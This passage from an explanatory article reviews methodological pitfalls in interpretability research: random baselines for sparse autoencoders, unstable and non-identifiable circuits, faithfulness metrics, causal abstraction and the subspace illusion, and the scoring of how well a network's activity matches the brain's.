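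Frequency is only part of the explanation. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three designs recovered almost none and still explained about 67% of the variation. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, many different dictionaries can rebuild the same data. Real activity may be less crowded, so the recovery rates don't transfer to language models. But the experiment shows that good reconstruction is weak evidence of having found the right features.

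Nobody has a list of the true features in a real network's activity, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random ones, all trained on activity from the language model Gemma 2 2B. Each SAE had 73,728 latents for 2,304 units.

- A frozen decoder has random directions that never change, so training can only adjust when each latent is active.
- A soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
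- A frozen encoder has random weights that determine what each latent responds to, and training adjusts only the threshold and the decoder.

They measured sparse probing, which is how well the single best latent identifies a concept such as a product category or the sentiment of a text, where guessing scores 0.5. They also measured causal editing. In one example, they transfer latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still has its people speaking French. These are the averages over three seeds for one SAE design at layer 12:

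| Measure | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The paper's abstract reports that the random baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one, so no single baseline did best on both. An appendix reports 30 comparisons per measure across several layers and models. The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 for reconstruction, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. So the best baseline on each measure nearly matches the trained SAEs, but "match" is too strong.

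The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to an unrelated direction. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. But even the tighter limit allows a similarity of about 0.3 to a learned direction.

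Similar caution applies to the interpretability score. It depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Both kinds of frozen decoder have a fully trained encoder, so it is unsurprising that the soft-frozen version scored close to the trained one. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. So the automated score was lower for random activation patterns, at least on average.

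The probing results are more damaging. There is no reason to expect a latent with random encoder weights to follow sentiment or any other concept, yet the best latent scored 0.64. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will follow a concept by chance. The salmon study had the same problem because it tested many volumes of brain.

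Heap and colleagues randomised the network and trained the dictionary normally, so a good score in their experiment is a reason to doubt that training put the features there. Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised part of the dictionary. The trained network's activity still contains everything it learned, and a random dictionary can give access to much of it, so a good score here is a reason to doubt that the network uses the dictionary's directions. Claiming that an SAE latent is a learned feature of the model requires both comparisons.

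### Latents that come back

If a dictionary listed the features a network really has, retraining it should produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activity from the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. In dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, only 30% recurred across seeds. TopK dictionaries depended more on the seed than those trained with a penalty on total activity, although TopK did best on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

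The other 70% may still be real features. If a model has far more features than the SAE has latents, two dictionaries can contain different subsets of them. But researchers can't treat either dictionary as complete, and if they report a finding about a particular latent, they should also check that a similar latent appears under other seeds.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) used retraining to test whether some latents that looked like artefacts came from SAE training. SAE latents are supposed to be rarely active, but some respond to between 10% and 50% of all tokens and are hard to describe. Sun and colleagues identified the directions that these dense latents span in a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed those directions from the model's activity and trained a new SAE on what was left. Very few dense latents appeared. When Sun and colleagues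 instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared again. The dense latents therefore reflect something in the model's activity and are not a by-product of SAE training.

An untrained copy of Gemma might have such directions too, and the retraining experiment included no comparison that could rule this out. Sun and colleagues have other evidence that the model uses some of them. Removing one of these directions changed the spread of the model's predictions much more than removing any of 50 randomly chosen latents did.

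### Three replies on behalf of SAEs

Heap and colleagues offer a defence themselves. Text already has a sparse structure, since any passage contains only a few of all possible words and topics. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z lists a few active features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed but the features are the same, so an SAE trained on the output can still find them. A random network would then pass on the structure of the text, and the SAE would recover it correctly. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser than they were. They leave open which effect matters more in language models. If it is the first, SAEs are working as intended on random networks and finding real features, but those features belong to the text,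 so a researcher still can't credit them to the model's training.

In some settings, the scores separate trained from random networks. Bricken and colleagues reported this in 2023 for a one-layer language model. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because rare words often correspond to meaningful concepts. A chess concept such as a fork, where one piece attacks two others at once, need not be rare, and it depends on the positions of several pieces. Othello has the same property, which is why probes could not recover the board from an untrained network. The possibility that a feature would appear without training is therefore a serious concern mainly for features that a reader could spot from individual words.

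Peng and colleagues argue that the disappointing results concern tasks in which researchers already know the concept they want. Classifiers built on SAE latents did no better than classifiers built directly on the model's activity in a benchmark of 113 such tasks, one of which was deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They think SAEs are more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, such as themes in news headlines that predict how many readers click.

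This reply is a good one for research on headlines. The researcher can check a theme the SAE suggests on new headlines, and it doesn't matter whether the language model learned the theme or passed it on from the text. But Peng and colleagues also include among the discoveries explanations of how language models do addition or complete a poem. Those are claims about the model, so they still need a comparison with random networks or an intervention.

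### Nulls that are too easy to beat

A null network can rule out an alternative explanation only if it has the property that explanation depends on. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) show how badly a convenient null can fail. They trained 36 networks to solve 12 equations from physics. The networks take a position and a time as input and return a quantity such as temperature. They looked in these networks for SAE latents that follow physical features, such as the steepness of a shock wave.

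One possible null shuffles a feature's values among the positions and times. Every feature in the study passed this test by more than five standard deviations. Shuffling turns a smooth pattern into something like static, and these networks compute smooth functions even before training. Any network, trained or not, can therefore match the original more easily than the shuffled version. The filtered noise that researchers used to check grid scores avoids this mistake because it is also smooth.

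For each of the six equations on which they developed the method, Patil and colleagues instead used 20 null networks, 5 untrained and 15 trained on the other five equations. A feature passed if the trained network's score exceeded the 95th percentile of the null scores. Of 25 features, only 13 now passed for the best latent and 16 for a linear probe. The steepness of the shock passed, with a probe R² of 0.85 against 0.43 for the null. For the spread of heat, probes scored close to 1 on every network, which left no room for training to make a difference.

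They then registered five predictions before training networks on three new equations. All five held in a comparison with 23 null networks for each equation. The clearest result was for the diffusion term in one of these equations, which a probe recovered with an R² of 0.99, compared with 0.15 for the null. They also checked how well each term could be predicted from position, time and the network's own output. This baseline reached at most 0.70 for the diffusion terms, so the hidden layer held information about them that was not easily available from the output. The baseline reached 0.81 to 0.96 for the terms that describe movement with the flow, and much of their apparent representation may be the output in another form.

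Beating even this stricter null does not show that a network learned to solve its equation. One set of networks failed almost completely, with an error of 98%, but their best latents beat the null on all four features tested.

Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, tested whether a network benefits from being wired like a fruit fly's visual system. The network had 45,669 units and about 1.5 million connections copied from a map of the fly's brain, and it learned to report the direction of a moving edge. Dhiman compared it with networks wired at random and tightened the comparison in steps. The table gives the comparison network's value minus the fly-wired network's after five training steps, so positive numbers favour the fly's wiring:

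| Starting weights | Comparison wiring | Difference in loss | Difference in activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a network trained with the fly's wiring | Random | 0.184 | 1.206 |
| Fresh for both | Random | −0.002 | 0.032 |
| Fresh for both | Shuffled, with each unit keeping its number of connections | 0.000 | −0.011 |

In the first comparison, the randomly wired network started from weights adapted to a different network's wiring. When it started from fresh weights instead, the fly-wired network no longer had any advantage in loss. The remaining difference in activity disappeared when each unit in the randomly wired network had as many incoming and outgoing connections as in the fly.

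The study is better evidence about the first comparison than about fly wiring. All its results come from 5 or 10 training steps. Always answering zero would give an average squared error of 0.5 per coordinate, and the freshly started networks had a loss of about 0.52. If Dhiman's loss is averaged over the two coordinates, as is usual, neither kind of network had begun to learn the task.

The shuffled null may also be too similar to the fly's wiring. Dhiman made 250,000 swaps, each of which changes two connections, so at least two thirds of the original wiring remained. The advantage in loss had already disappeared in the comparison with fully random wiring, but the claim that wiring has no effect on activity depends on this partial shuffle.

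## Test circuits and causal explanations against alternatives

A trained network that beats every null network has probably learned something, but it may not use what it learned. To find out, researchers change the network's activity and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. A match is stronger evidence of use than decoding, which shows only that the activity varies with some quantity. But researchers must also choose how to intervene, and several incompatible explanations can pass the same test.

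### Patching, ablation and circuits

Suppose one hidden unit of the carpet network seems to carry floor area. Room A measures 3 by 4 metres and its carpet costs €10 per square metre, so the bill is €120. Room B measures 4 by 5 metres and its carpet costs €30 per square metre, so the bill is €600. In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on room B, stores the unit's activity, and then runs the network on room A with the stored value substituted. If the network uses the unit to represent area, the output should be €200, which is B's 20 square metres at A's price of €10. If the unit carried the finished bill, the output would be €600. If nothing later in the network depends on the unit, the output stays at €120, although a probe could still read area from the unit perfectly.

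Ablation removes a unit's information without supplying a specific alternative, for example by setting the unit's activity to zero or to its average. To find circuits, researchers measure how much patching each connection changes the output, keep the connections with the largest effects and ablate the rest. If the remaining circuit still behaves like the full network, they call it faithful. Patching every connection separately takes too long in a large model, so faster methods such as edge attribution patching estimate the effects from the network's response to tiny changes.

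Wang and colleagues found the most studied circuit in the language model GPT-2 small. If a sentence mentions that Mary and John went shopping and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model predicts "Mary", the indirect object. In their account, some attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between words) detect the repeated name and signal its position. Other heads then copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence. To measure faithfulness, they subtracted the score for the wrong name from the score for the correct one, for both the circuit and the full model. The circuit's difference was 87% of the full model's.

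### Choices behind a faithfulness score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other ways:

| Choice | Options | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement activity | The average over other prompts, or the activity from one other prompt | Lower with one other prompt, though clearly so only when cutting nodes |
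| What to cut | Whole components (nodes) or single connections (edges) | Much higher with edges |
| Word positions | Specific positions or all of them | Lower with all positions |
| Test prompts | The correct name comes first or second | Higher when it comes second |
| Prompts for the average | Few or many | Higher with many |
| Calculation | Average the differences and then divide, or divide for each prompt and then average | Higher when dividing first |

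Some combinations of choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Whether researchers average before or after dividing can also change the score a great deal. Suppose the full model's differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the differences first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. A good average can also hide large errors in both directions. Miller and colleagues found a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent on individual prompts.

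A circuit may score above 100% because it leaves out components that work against the answer. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) suggests this explanation for a circuit that scored 3.48 times as high as the full model. It also notes that earlier work included roughly the first quarter of a model's layers in the circuit without testing them, which makes a circuit look smaller than it is.

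The replacement activity partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. If a researcher replaces activity with its average over sentences that differ only in their names, the average still indicates that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Setting the activity to zero removes that information too, so the circuit also has to determine that a name should come next.

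Miller and colleagues showed that the choice of ablation, meaning how a component's activity is removed or replaced, can change which connections count as part of a circuit. They used a tiny transformer compiled from a program rather than trained, so its workings were known. It outputs the share of characters so far that are an "x". One connection carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input, so replacing its activity with activity from another input changes nothing, while setting it to zero breaks the program. An earlier study had counted this connection as part of the correct circuit but tested search algorithms using replacements from other inputs, and the algorithms appeared to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly. They conclude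 that a set of prompts does not define a best circuit until the researcher also specifies the ablation. The seven earlier studies they surveyed had each used a different combination of methodological choices.

### How much a circuit varies

Researchers usually report a single circuit found with one set of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treated the circuit as an estimate and measured its variability. They calculated the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small. Across prompts of the same kind, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half its average effect. When they estimated the effects with edge attribution patching instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

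They then redrew the prompts at random from the original set 100 times, repeated the search each time and compared the resulting circuits. They measured overlap as the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. For example, two circuits of 20 edges that share 15 have an overlap of 15/25, or 0.6. Overlap averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. It was higher with newly generated prompts (0.79) and with paraphrased ones (0.80), although one task had no paraphrases.

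Changing the search method could alter the circuit more than changing the prompts. In one task, the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Méloux and colleagues tried seven search settings on a small Llama model. Six of the resulting circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts, so this score is no basis for choosing among them. Yet two of the six overlapped by less than 0.1 with the median circuit. The other two tasks are weaker evidence of instability, because every circuit disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, and a search that fails to reproduce the behaviour can be expected to return different circuits under different settings.

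Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 redrawn sets. As they acknowledge, the measure gives every edge equal weight, so a circuit could fall below the threshold even if its core edges stay the same and only the others change. Reporting how often each edge appears would reveal such a core without further experiments.

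### Hypothesis tests for circuits

A faithfulness score also needs a comparison. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned three common expectations about circuits into statistical tests.

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better on about half of the prompts. Shi and colleagues allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
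- **Independence:** once the circuit has been removed, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance. Any relation means that the rest of the network still has information relevant to the task.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

They applied the tests to two compiled programs and four circuits that researchers had found by hand in trained transformers:

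| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence (small transformer) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming the next variable in a code description (small transformer) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The circuit for later years kept the same faithfulness after losing about half its edges, and the indirect-object circuit after losing about a fifth.

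These tests are strict. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does better than the model, but not by how much, so a circuit that is always very slightly worse fails, while one that does far better on half the prompts and far worse on the other half passes. A circuit also passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data don't show a problem, which is more likely with few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real difference.

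Two other tests are more lenient and compare the circuit with random circuits from the same model. The sufficiency test checks whether the circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random ones. Both GPT-2 circuits passed even when each random circuit was 90% of the size of the whole model. The partial necessity test checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one. All four circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, and all but the circuit for naming variables passed when the random circuits came from the whole model.

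So these circuits are far from arbitrary, but they are incomplete and include unnecessary parts. The random circuits come from the same trained model, so they test whether researchers found the right part of the network. They can't show that training created the mechanism, because that requires comparing it with null networks.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Circuits could be unstable because estimates are noisy or because several explanations fit equally well, which is called non-identifiability. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) removed most of the uncertainty about the search by studying networks small enough to examine exhaustively.

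The main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs A and B is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways. It could compute "A or B" and "A and B", then check that the first is true and the second false. It could also compute "A without B" and "B without A", then check whether either is true.

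They tried two strategies. In the first, they listed every possible circuit and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. For each of these, they listed every way to assign each unit a logical operation consistent with its activity. This produced 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

In the second, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. An assignment counted only if patching those units always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 such assignments, including some for each algorithm. Both algorithms therefore passed a complete set of interventions on the same network.

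The number of explanations grew with network size. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had just one interpretation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to four operations.

These counts probably exaggerate how much the explanations differ. A circuit with one redundant connection added counts as a new circuit, and many of the interpretations may differ in only one unit. XOR also has only four possible inputs (apart from the noise that the researchers added), so matching the network's behaviour rules out few explanations. A language model handles far more inputs, which should rule out more explanations, but it also has far more components that could be combined into explanations. The problem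 isn't confined to logic puzzles, since Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is the formal version of the second strategy. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if researchers can match the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables so that corresponding interventions have the same effect in both. A variable need not correspond to particular units, so researchers first apply an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activity in new coordinates. The test then works like patching:

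1. Run the network on two inputs and apply the map to both states.
2. Replace the coordinates that stand for one variable in the first state with those from the second.
3. Reverse the map, let the network finish and compare its output with the algorithm's after the same swap.

The share of matching outputs is called the interchange intervention accuracy. In distributed alignment search, the usual method, researchers train the map to maximize this accuracy. They normally restrict the map to rotations, which is sensible if the network stores its variables linearly. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction.

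Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without it the test is empty. Any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be counted, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
- In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The layers can accommodate the algorithm's steps in the right order.
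- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because each input produces a unique internal state. A flexible enough map can identify both inputs in a swap from their states and choose coordinates so that each swap produces a state with the output the algorithm requires. The map then performs the algorithm's computation itself, much as a flexible probe can compute the quantity it is supposed to read.

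The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a map can be learned from limited data, and it doesn't cover networks that fail the task. Sutter and colleagues' experiments address both questions. They trained alignment maps for the indirect-object task on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The algorithm they tested had one intermediate variable, the order of the names. With a powerful nonlinear map, accuracy reached 100% even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a simpler task with a small network, however, accuracy for one of three algorithms never rose above about 50% with any map, which the researchers attribute to the map's limited capacity.

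Allowing only linear maps makes the test informative again. For the largest model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance, and came close to 100% only at the end. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even they may have learned some of the task. A linear map can also miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly.

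Testing on new material also makes the test more informative. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear maps had low accuracy. An alignment map should therefore work on names and sentence patterns not used in its training, and it should do better on the trained network than an equally flexible map does on a random one.

### The subspace illusion

Linear maps can mislead as well. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe a network with one input x, three hidden units and an output:

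hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the input's effect to the output.

A researcher now patches the activity from an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1, but only along the direction halfway between the first two units. The two states, (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), differ along this direction only because the first unit differs. The patch adds 2 to both the first and second units, so the new state is (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as a successful patch of the third unit would give. The researcher might wrongly conclude that this direction carries the input to the output, when the patch changed the output through the second unit, a pathway the network never uses.

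Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the names in one MLP layer (a block of ordinary hidden units between attention layers). Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the whole layer slightly increased that preference. They also found a direction with a larger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, so finding a direction that works is no evidence that this layer learned to represent the order of the names.

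The method worked much better on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The reduction was 140.7% there, and still 127.5% after a similar correction. The direction in the residual stream also closely matched the one to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a network's activity naturally varies along directions that have no effect on later layers, so even a correct direction will often include a part that has no effect. By their calculation, the correction would also rule out the third unit of the small network, because removing that part lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8.

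That result depends on Wu and colleagues keeping the remaining part of the direction at its shortened length, whereas the patching formula calls for a direction of length 1. With length 1, the output is 5 again and the third unit passes. But the illusory direction also passes, because only one direction in this network affects the output and both corrected patches lie along it. The small network therefore shows how the illusion arises, but not whether the correction detects it.

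Wu and colleagues object to the score used for the GPT-2 result. The patch in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. They note that lowering the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would also count as a reduction of about 50%. This is a fair warning about the score, but GPT-2 initially favoured the correct name much more strongly, by about 33 to 1 on average. A reduction of 46.7% would lower those odds to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that three components with such an effect would be enough to change the answer.

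A stronger criticism concerns their second experiment, in which they looked for directions that make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues note that such a direction only has to produce the other prompt's answer, like a unit in the carpet network that turns A's bill into €600. Finding one therefore doesn't show how the model recalls locations.

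The two groups dispute terms but agree about where GPT-2 represents the order of the names. In Wu and colleagues' own search, interventions changed the answer as predicted in about 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. The danger is greatest when researchers train a direction to change the output and then cite that change as evidence. The interventions on Othello-GPT avoided this problem because the researchers had trained their probes only to read the board.

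### Whether prediction and control are enough

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Méloux and colleagues, discusses the pragmatic response that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. Wu and colleagues likewise judge an explanation by how well it lets them control the model. This is reasonable for many purposes. For example, an engineer who wants a model to stop revealing passwords needs a change that works reliably on new prompts, and whether that change uses the model's normal pathway matters less.

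A claim of emergence requires more because it names a particular representation and credits training with producing it. Two explanations of the XOR network may both allow perfect control, even though some units compute "A or B" in one and no unit does in the other. A researcher who has found only the first can't claim that the network came to represent "A or B". Perfect control also doesn't show that training produced the representation, since Sutter and colleagues' maps achieved such control in randomly initialized language models. These interventions also don't test whether the stated task was responsible or whether other training runs would give the same result.

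Researchers can still make a narrower claim about what the successful explanations have in common. If every circuit that reproduces the behaviour includes the same attention head, the behaviour depends on that head under the chosen ablation, even if the explanations differ on what the head computes. To make this claim, researchers have to search for alternative circuits and report the ones they find.

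## Compare a network with a brain

Researchers can edit any unit of a network, but they can rarely do the same in a brain. To argue that the two share a representation, they usually give both the same images, sounds or sentences and measure how closely the network's activity matches the brain's. A close match alone doesn't show that the network represents the world as the brain does, or that the brain is solving something like the network's training task, though researchers often draw both conclusions from it.

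### How researchers score the match

The most common method is neural regression, which works like a linear probe with a neuron's recorded activity as the label. Researchers fit a weighted sum of one layer's units to predict the neuron's response to a few hundred or a few thousand stimuli, then test it on stimuli left out of the fitting. With brain scans, they predict the activity of a voxel, a small volume of tissue, instead of a neuron. They repeat this for every neuron or voxel and often report the median score for the best layer.

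In representational similarity analysis (RSA), the researcher calculates how much activity differs between each pair of stimuli, once in the brain and once in the network, then correlates the two lists of differences without fitting any weights.

Regression and RSA can disagree about the same network. Suppose a brain region has one neuron that follows an object's width and one that follows its height. The network has the same two units, except that its width unit is ten times as active. Regression predicts both neurons perfectly, because a weight of one tenth undoes the difference. In RSA, the width unit dominates the network's distances. For four objects whose width and height are each 1 or 2, the straight-line distances in the brain and the network have a correlation of only about 0.50.

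Both methods need a noise ceiling, the best score that the quality of the recordings allows. A neuron responds a little differently each time it receives the same stimulus. If two repeats of an experiment correlate at 0.64, even a perfect model would correlate with either repeat at only √0.64, or 0.8. A model with a raw correlation of 0.6 therefore reaches 75% of the ceiling. Other researchers use as their reference how well one animal's neurons predict another's. That score is a useful comparison but not a strict limit, since a network may have far more units than anyone recorded in the other animal.

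A single accuracy score can also hide what a network gets right. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) breaks a brain region's reproducible responses into separate dimensions and measures how well a network recovers each one. It reports that networks with similar overall accuracy can recover different dimensions, and it compares each network with the profile recovered from another person's brain.

### Many losses, one solution

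In their 2022 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues object to the second conclusion, that a match reveals what the brain is optimising. Different losses can have the same or nearly the same best solution. A brain that represents floor area might be pricing carpet, estimating paint for a ceiling or choosing a heater, and recordings of its area neurons would look alike in all three cases. One loss can also have several solutions. Evolution may have found one and the training algorithm another, so a network trained on exactly the right loss could still look nothing like the brain.

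Studies of hearing and navigation suggest that both problems are real. *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks* (2023) found that speech models trained without labels matched activity in the auditory system at least as well as models trained with labels. In *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, a recurrent network learned to path integrate and keep its position decodable, and it developed units resembling place cells without relying on grid cells.

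Schaeffer and colleagues still think some comparisons are useful. Any system that finds ripe apples in colour photographs will need some representation of round red objects, so researchers can reasonably predict one in the brain. But a large population of neurons can carry that information in many ways, and the task doesn't determine which. The task therefore explains a match in what a whole population represents more easily than a match in the firing of single neurons, which is the kind of match the grid-cell papers reported.

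### The mouse entorhinal cortex

One network in the dispute over grid cells scored almost perfectly. In 2021, Nayebi and colleagues analysed 620 neurons recorded from the medial entorhinal cortex of 12 mice while the mice searched for food in a square arena. Most cells in this region have irregular firing maps and are not clear grid cells, and the researchers wanted a model that covered all the region's cells.

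They first measured how well neurons in other mice predict a mouse's neurons. Matching each neuron with the most similar neuron in other mice captured about half of the variation in its firing map. Using weighted sums of many neurons raised the typical correlation above 0.8. They then replaced the other mice with trained networks. The best network, a gated recurrent network with non-negative units and place-cell targets, explained nearly 100% of what other mice could explain.

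Schaeffer and colleagues were puzzled that networks trained this way predicted the region so well, because in their sweep such networks had developed few grid units and only one lattice spacing.

The score may be part of the explanation, because a median over neurons hardly changes if a network fails on a minority of them, and grid cells are a minority. It can't be the whole explanation, since Nayebi and colleagues reported that their best network also predicted grid cells better than a simple model made mostly of grid units did. But they doubted that the entorhinal cortex simply is such a network, and suggested that recordings from an animal in an empty box were too easy a test to prove the model wrong.

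### Effective dimensionality

Schaeffer and colleagues proposed another explanation: the successful networks may just give the regression more to work with. They measured this with effective dimensionality, also called the participation ratio:

effective dimensionality = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Here the λs are the eigenvalues of the network's activity, which measure how much the activity varies along each principal direction. If it varies equally along four directions, with eigenvalues (1, 1, 1, 1), the result is 4²/4 = 4. If the eigenvalues are (9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2), nearly all the variation lies along one of the four directions, and the result is 10²/81.38, or about 1.2.

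A regression can combine many independent patterns to closely fit almost any firing map. Schaeffer and colleagues trained five recurrent architectures with five seeds each and compared their effective dimensionality with the scores Nayebi and colleagues had published. Networks with higher dimensionality had higher scores. Schaeffer and colleagues warned that this correlation was not yet strong evidence, and they couldn't check it against the original analysis because its code was not public.

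They also predicted that others would find the same pattern in other senses and species. In their 2023 reply, Schaeffer and colleagues cite two independent confirmations, one from macaque visual cortex and one from brain scans of people listening to sounds. In all three cases, the score rose roughly in line with the logarithm of effective dimensionality.

The vision study is the most thorough. *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* (Elmoznino and Bonner, 2024) compared 568 network layers with recordings from inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing that supports object recognition. Layers with higher dimensionality predicted the recordings better. This trend held within trained networks, within untrained networks, and among copies of the same layer from networks trained on different tasks. It also appeared in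 RSA, so the flexibility of regression can't fully explain it.

High dimensionality might still be a real similarity to the brain. Elmoznino and Bonner found that it also helped networks learn new object categories, an ability that animals need. But their simulations imply that high-dimensional networks should generally predict neurons better even if the brain's representation has few dimensions. They acknowledge that better predictions from high-dimensional networks therefore can't show that the visual cortex is high-dimensional.

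### Evidence against the dimensionality account

Dimensionality ignores which directions the brain uses. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, split the regression's error into one part for each principal direction i of the network's activity:

error = Σ WᵢEᵢ

Wᵢ, called the alignment, is the share of the brain's response that lies along direction i. Eᵢ is the fraction of that share that the regression still gets wrong after p training stimuli. Eᵢ is proportional to 1/(pλᵢ + κ)², where λᵢ is the eigenvalue for direction i and κ depends on the eigenvalues, p and the regression's penalty on large weights. The regression therefore learns directions with large eigenvalues first.

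The two sets of eigenvalues above illustrate the consequence. The formula is an approximation meant for much larger datasets, but with ten training stimuli, a penalty of 0.68 and both networks scaled to the same total variation, it gives these errors:

| Network | Brain uses the network's first direction | Brain uses its last direction |
|---|---|---|
| Four equal directions (dimensionality 4) | 0.3% | 0.3% |
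| One dominant direction (dimensionality 1.2) | 0.02% | 15% |

A high-dimensional network is the safer choice if nobody knows which direction the brain uses, but a low-dimensional network does better if its dominant direction happens to match the brain's.

Canatar and colleagues tested 516 layers from 32 vision networks and found that effective dimensionality was not well correlated with error in predicting brain responses. They also compared a trained network with an untrained copy by combining the eigenvalues of one with the alignment of the other. For IT cortex, the trained network's alignment gave low error with either set of eigenvalues, so training had improved the predictions mainly by aligning the network's directions more closely with the brain's.

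The two vision studies measured dimensionality differently. Elmoznino and Bonner first averaged each feature over the whole image and mostly compared networks with the same architecture, whereas Canatar and colleagues kept the full activity and compared many architectures. Elmoznino and Bonner found a weaker trend without the averaging, and they advise against comparing dimensionality across very different architectures, because architecture alone can change it. That advice also weakens the original conjecture about mice, which rests on a comparison of five architectures. Dimensionality remains a plausible reason for some of the high scores, and researchers should report it, but it doesn't explain the entorhinal result by itself.

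### Untrained language models and shuffled sentences

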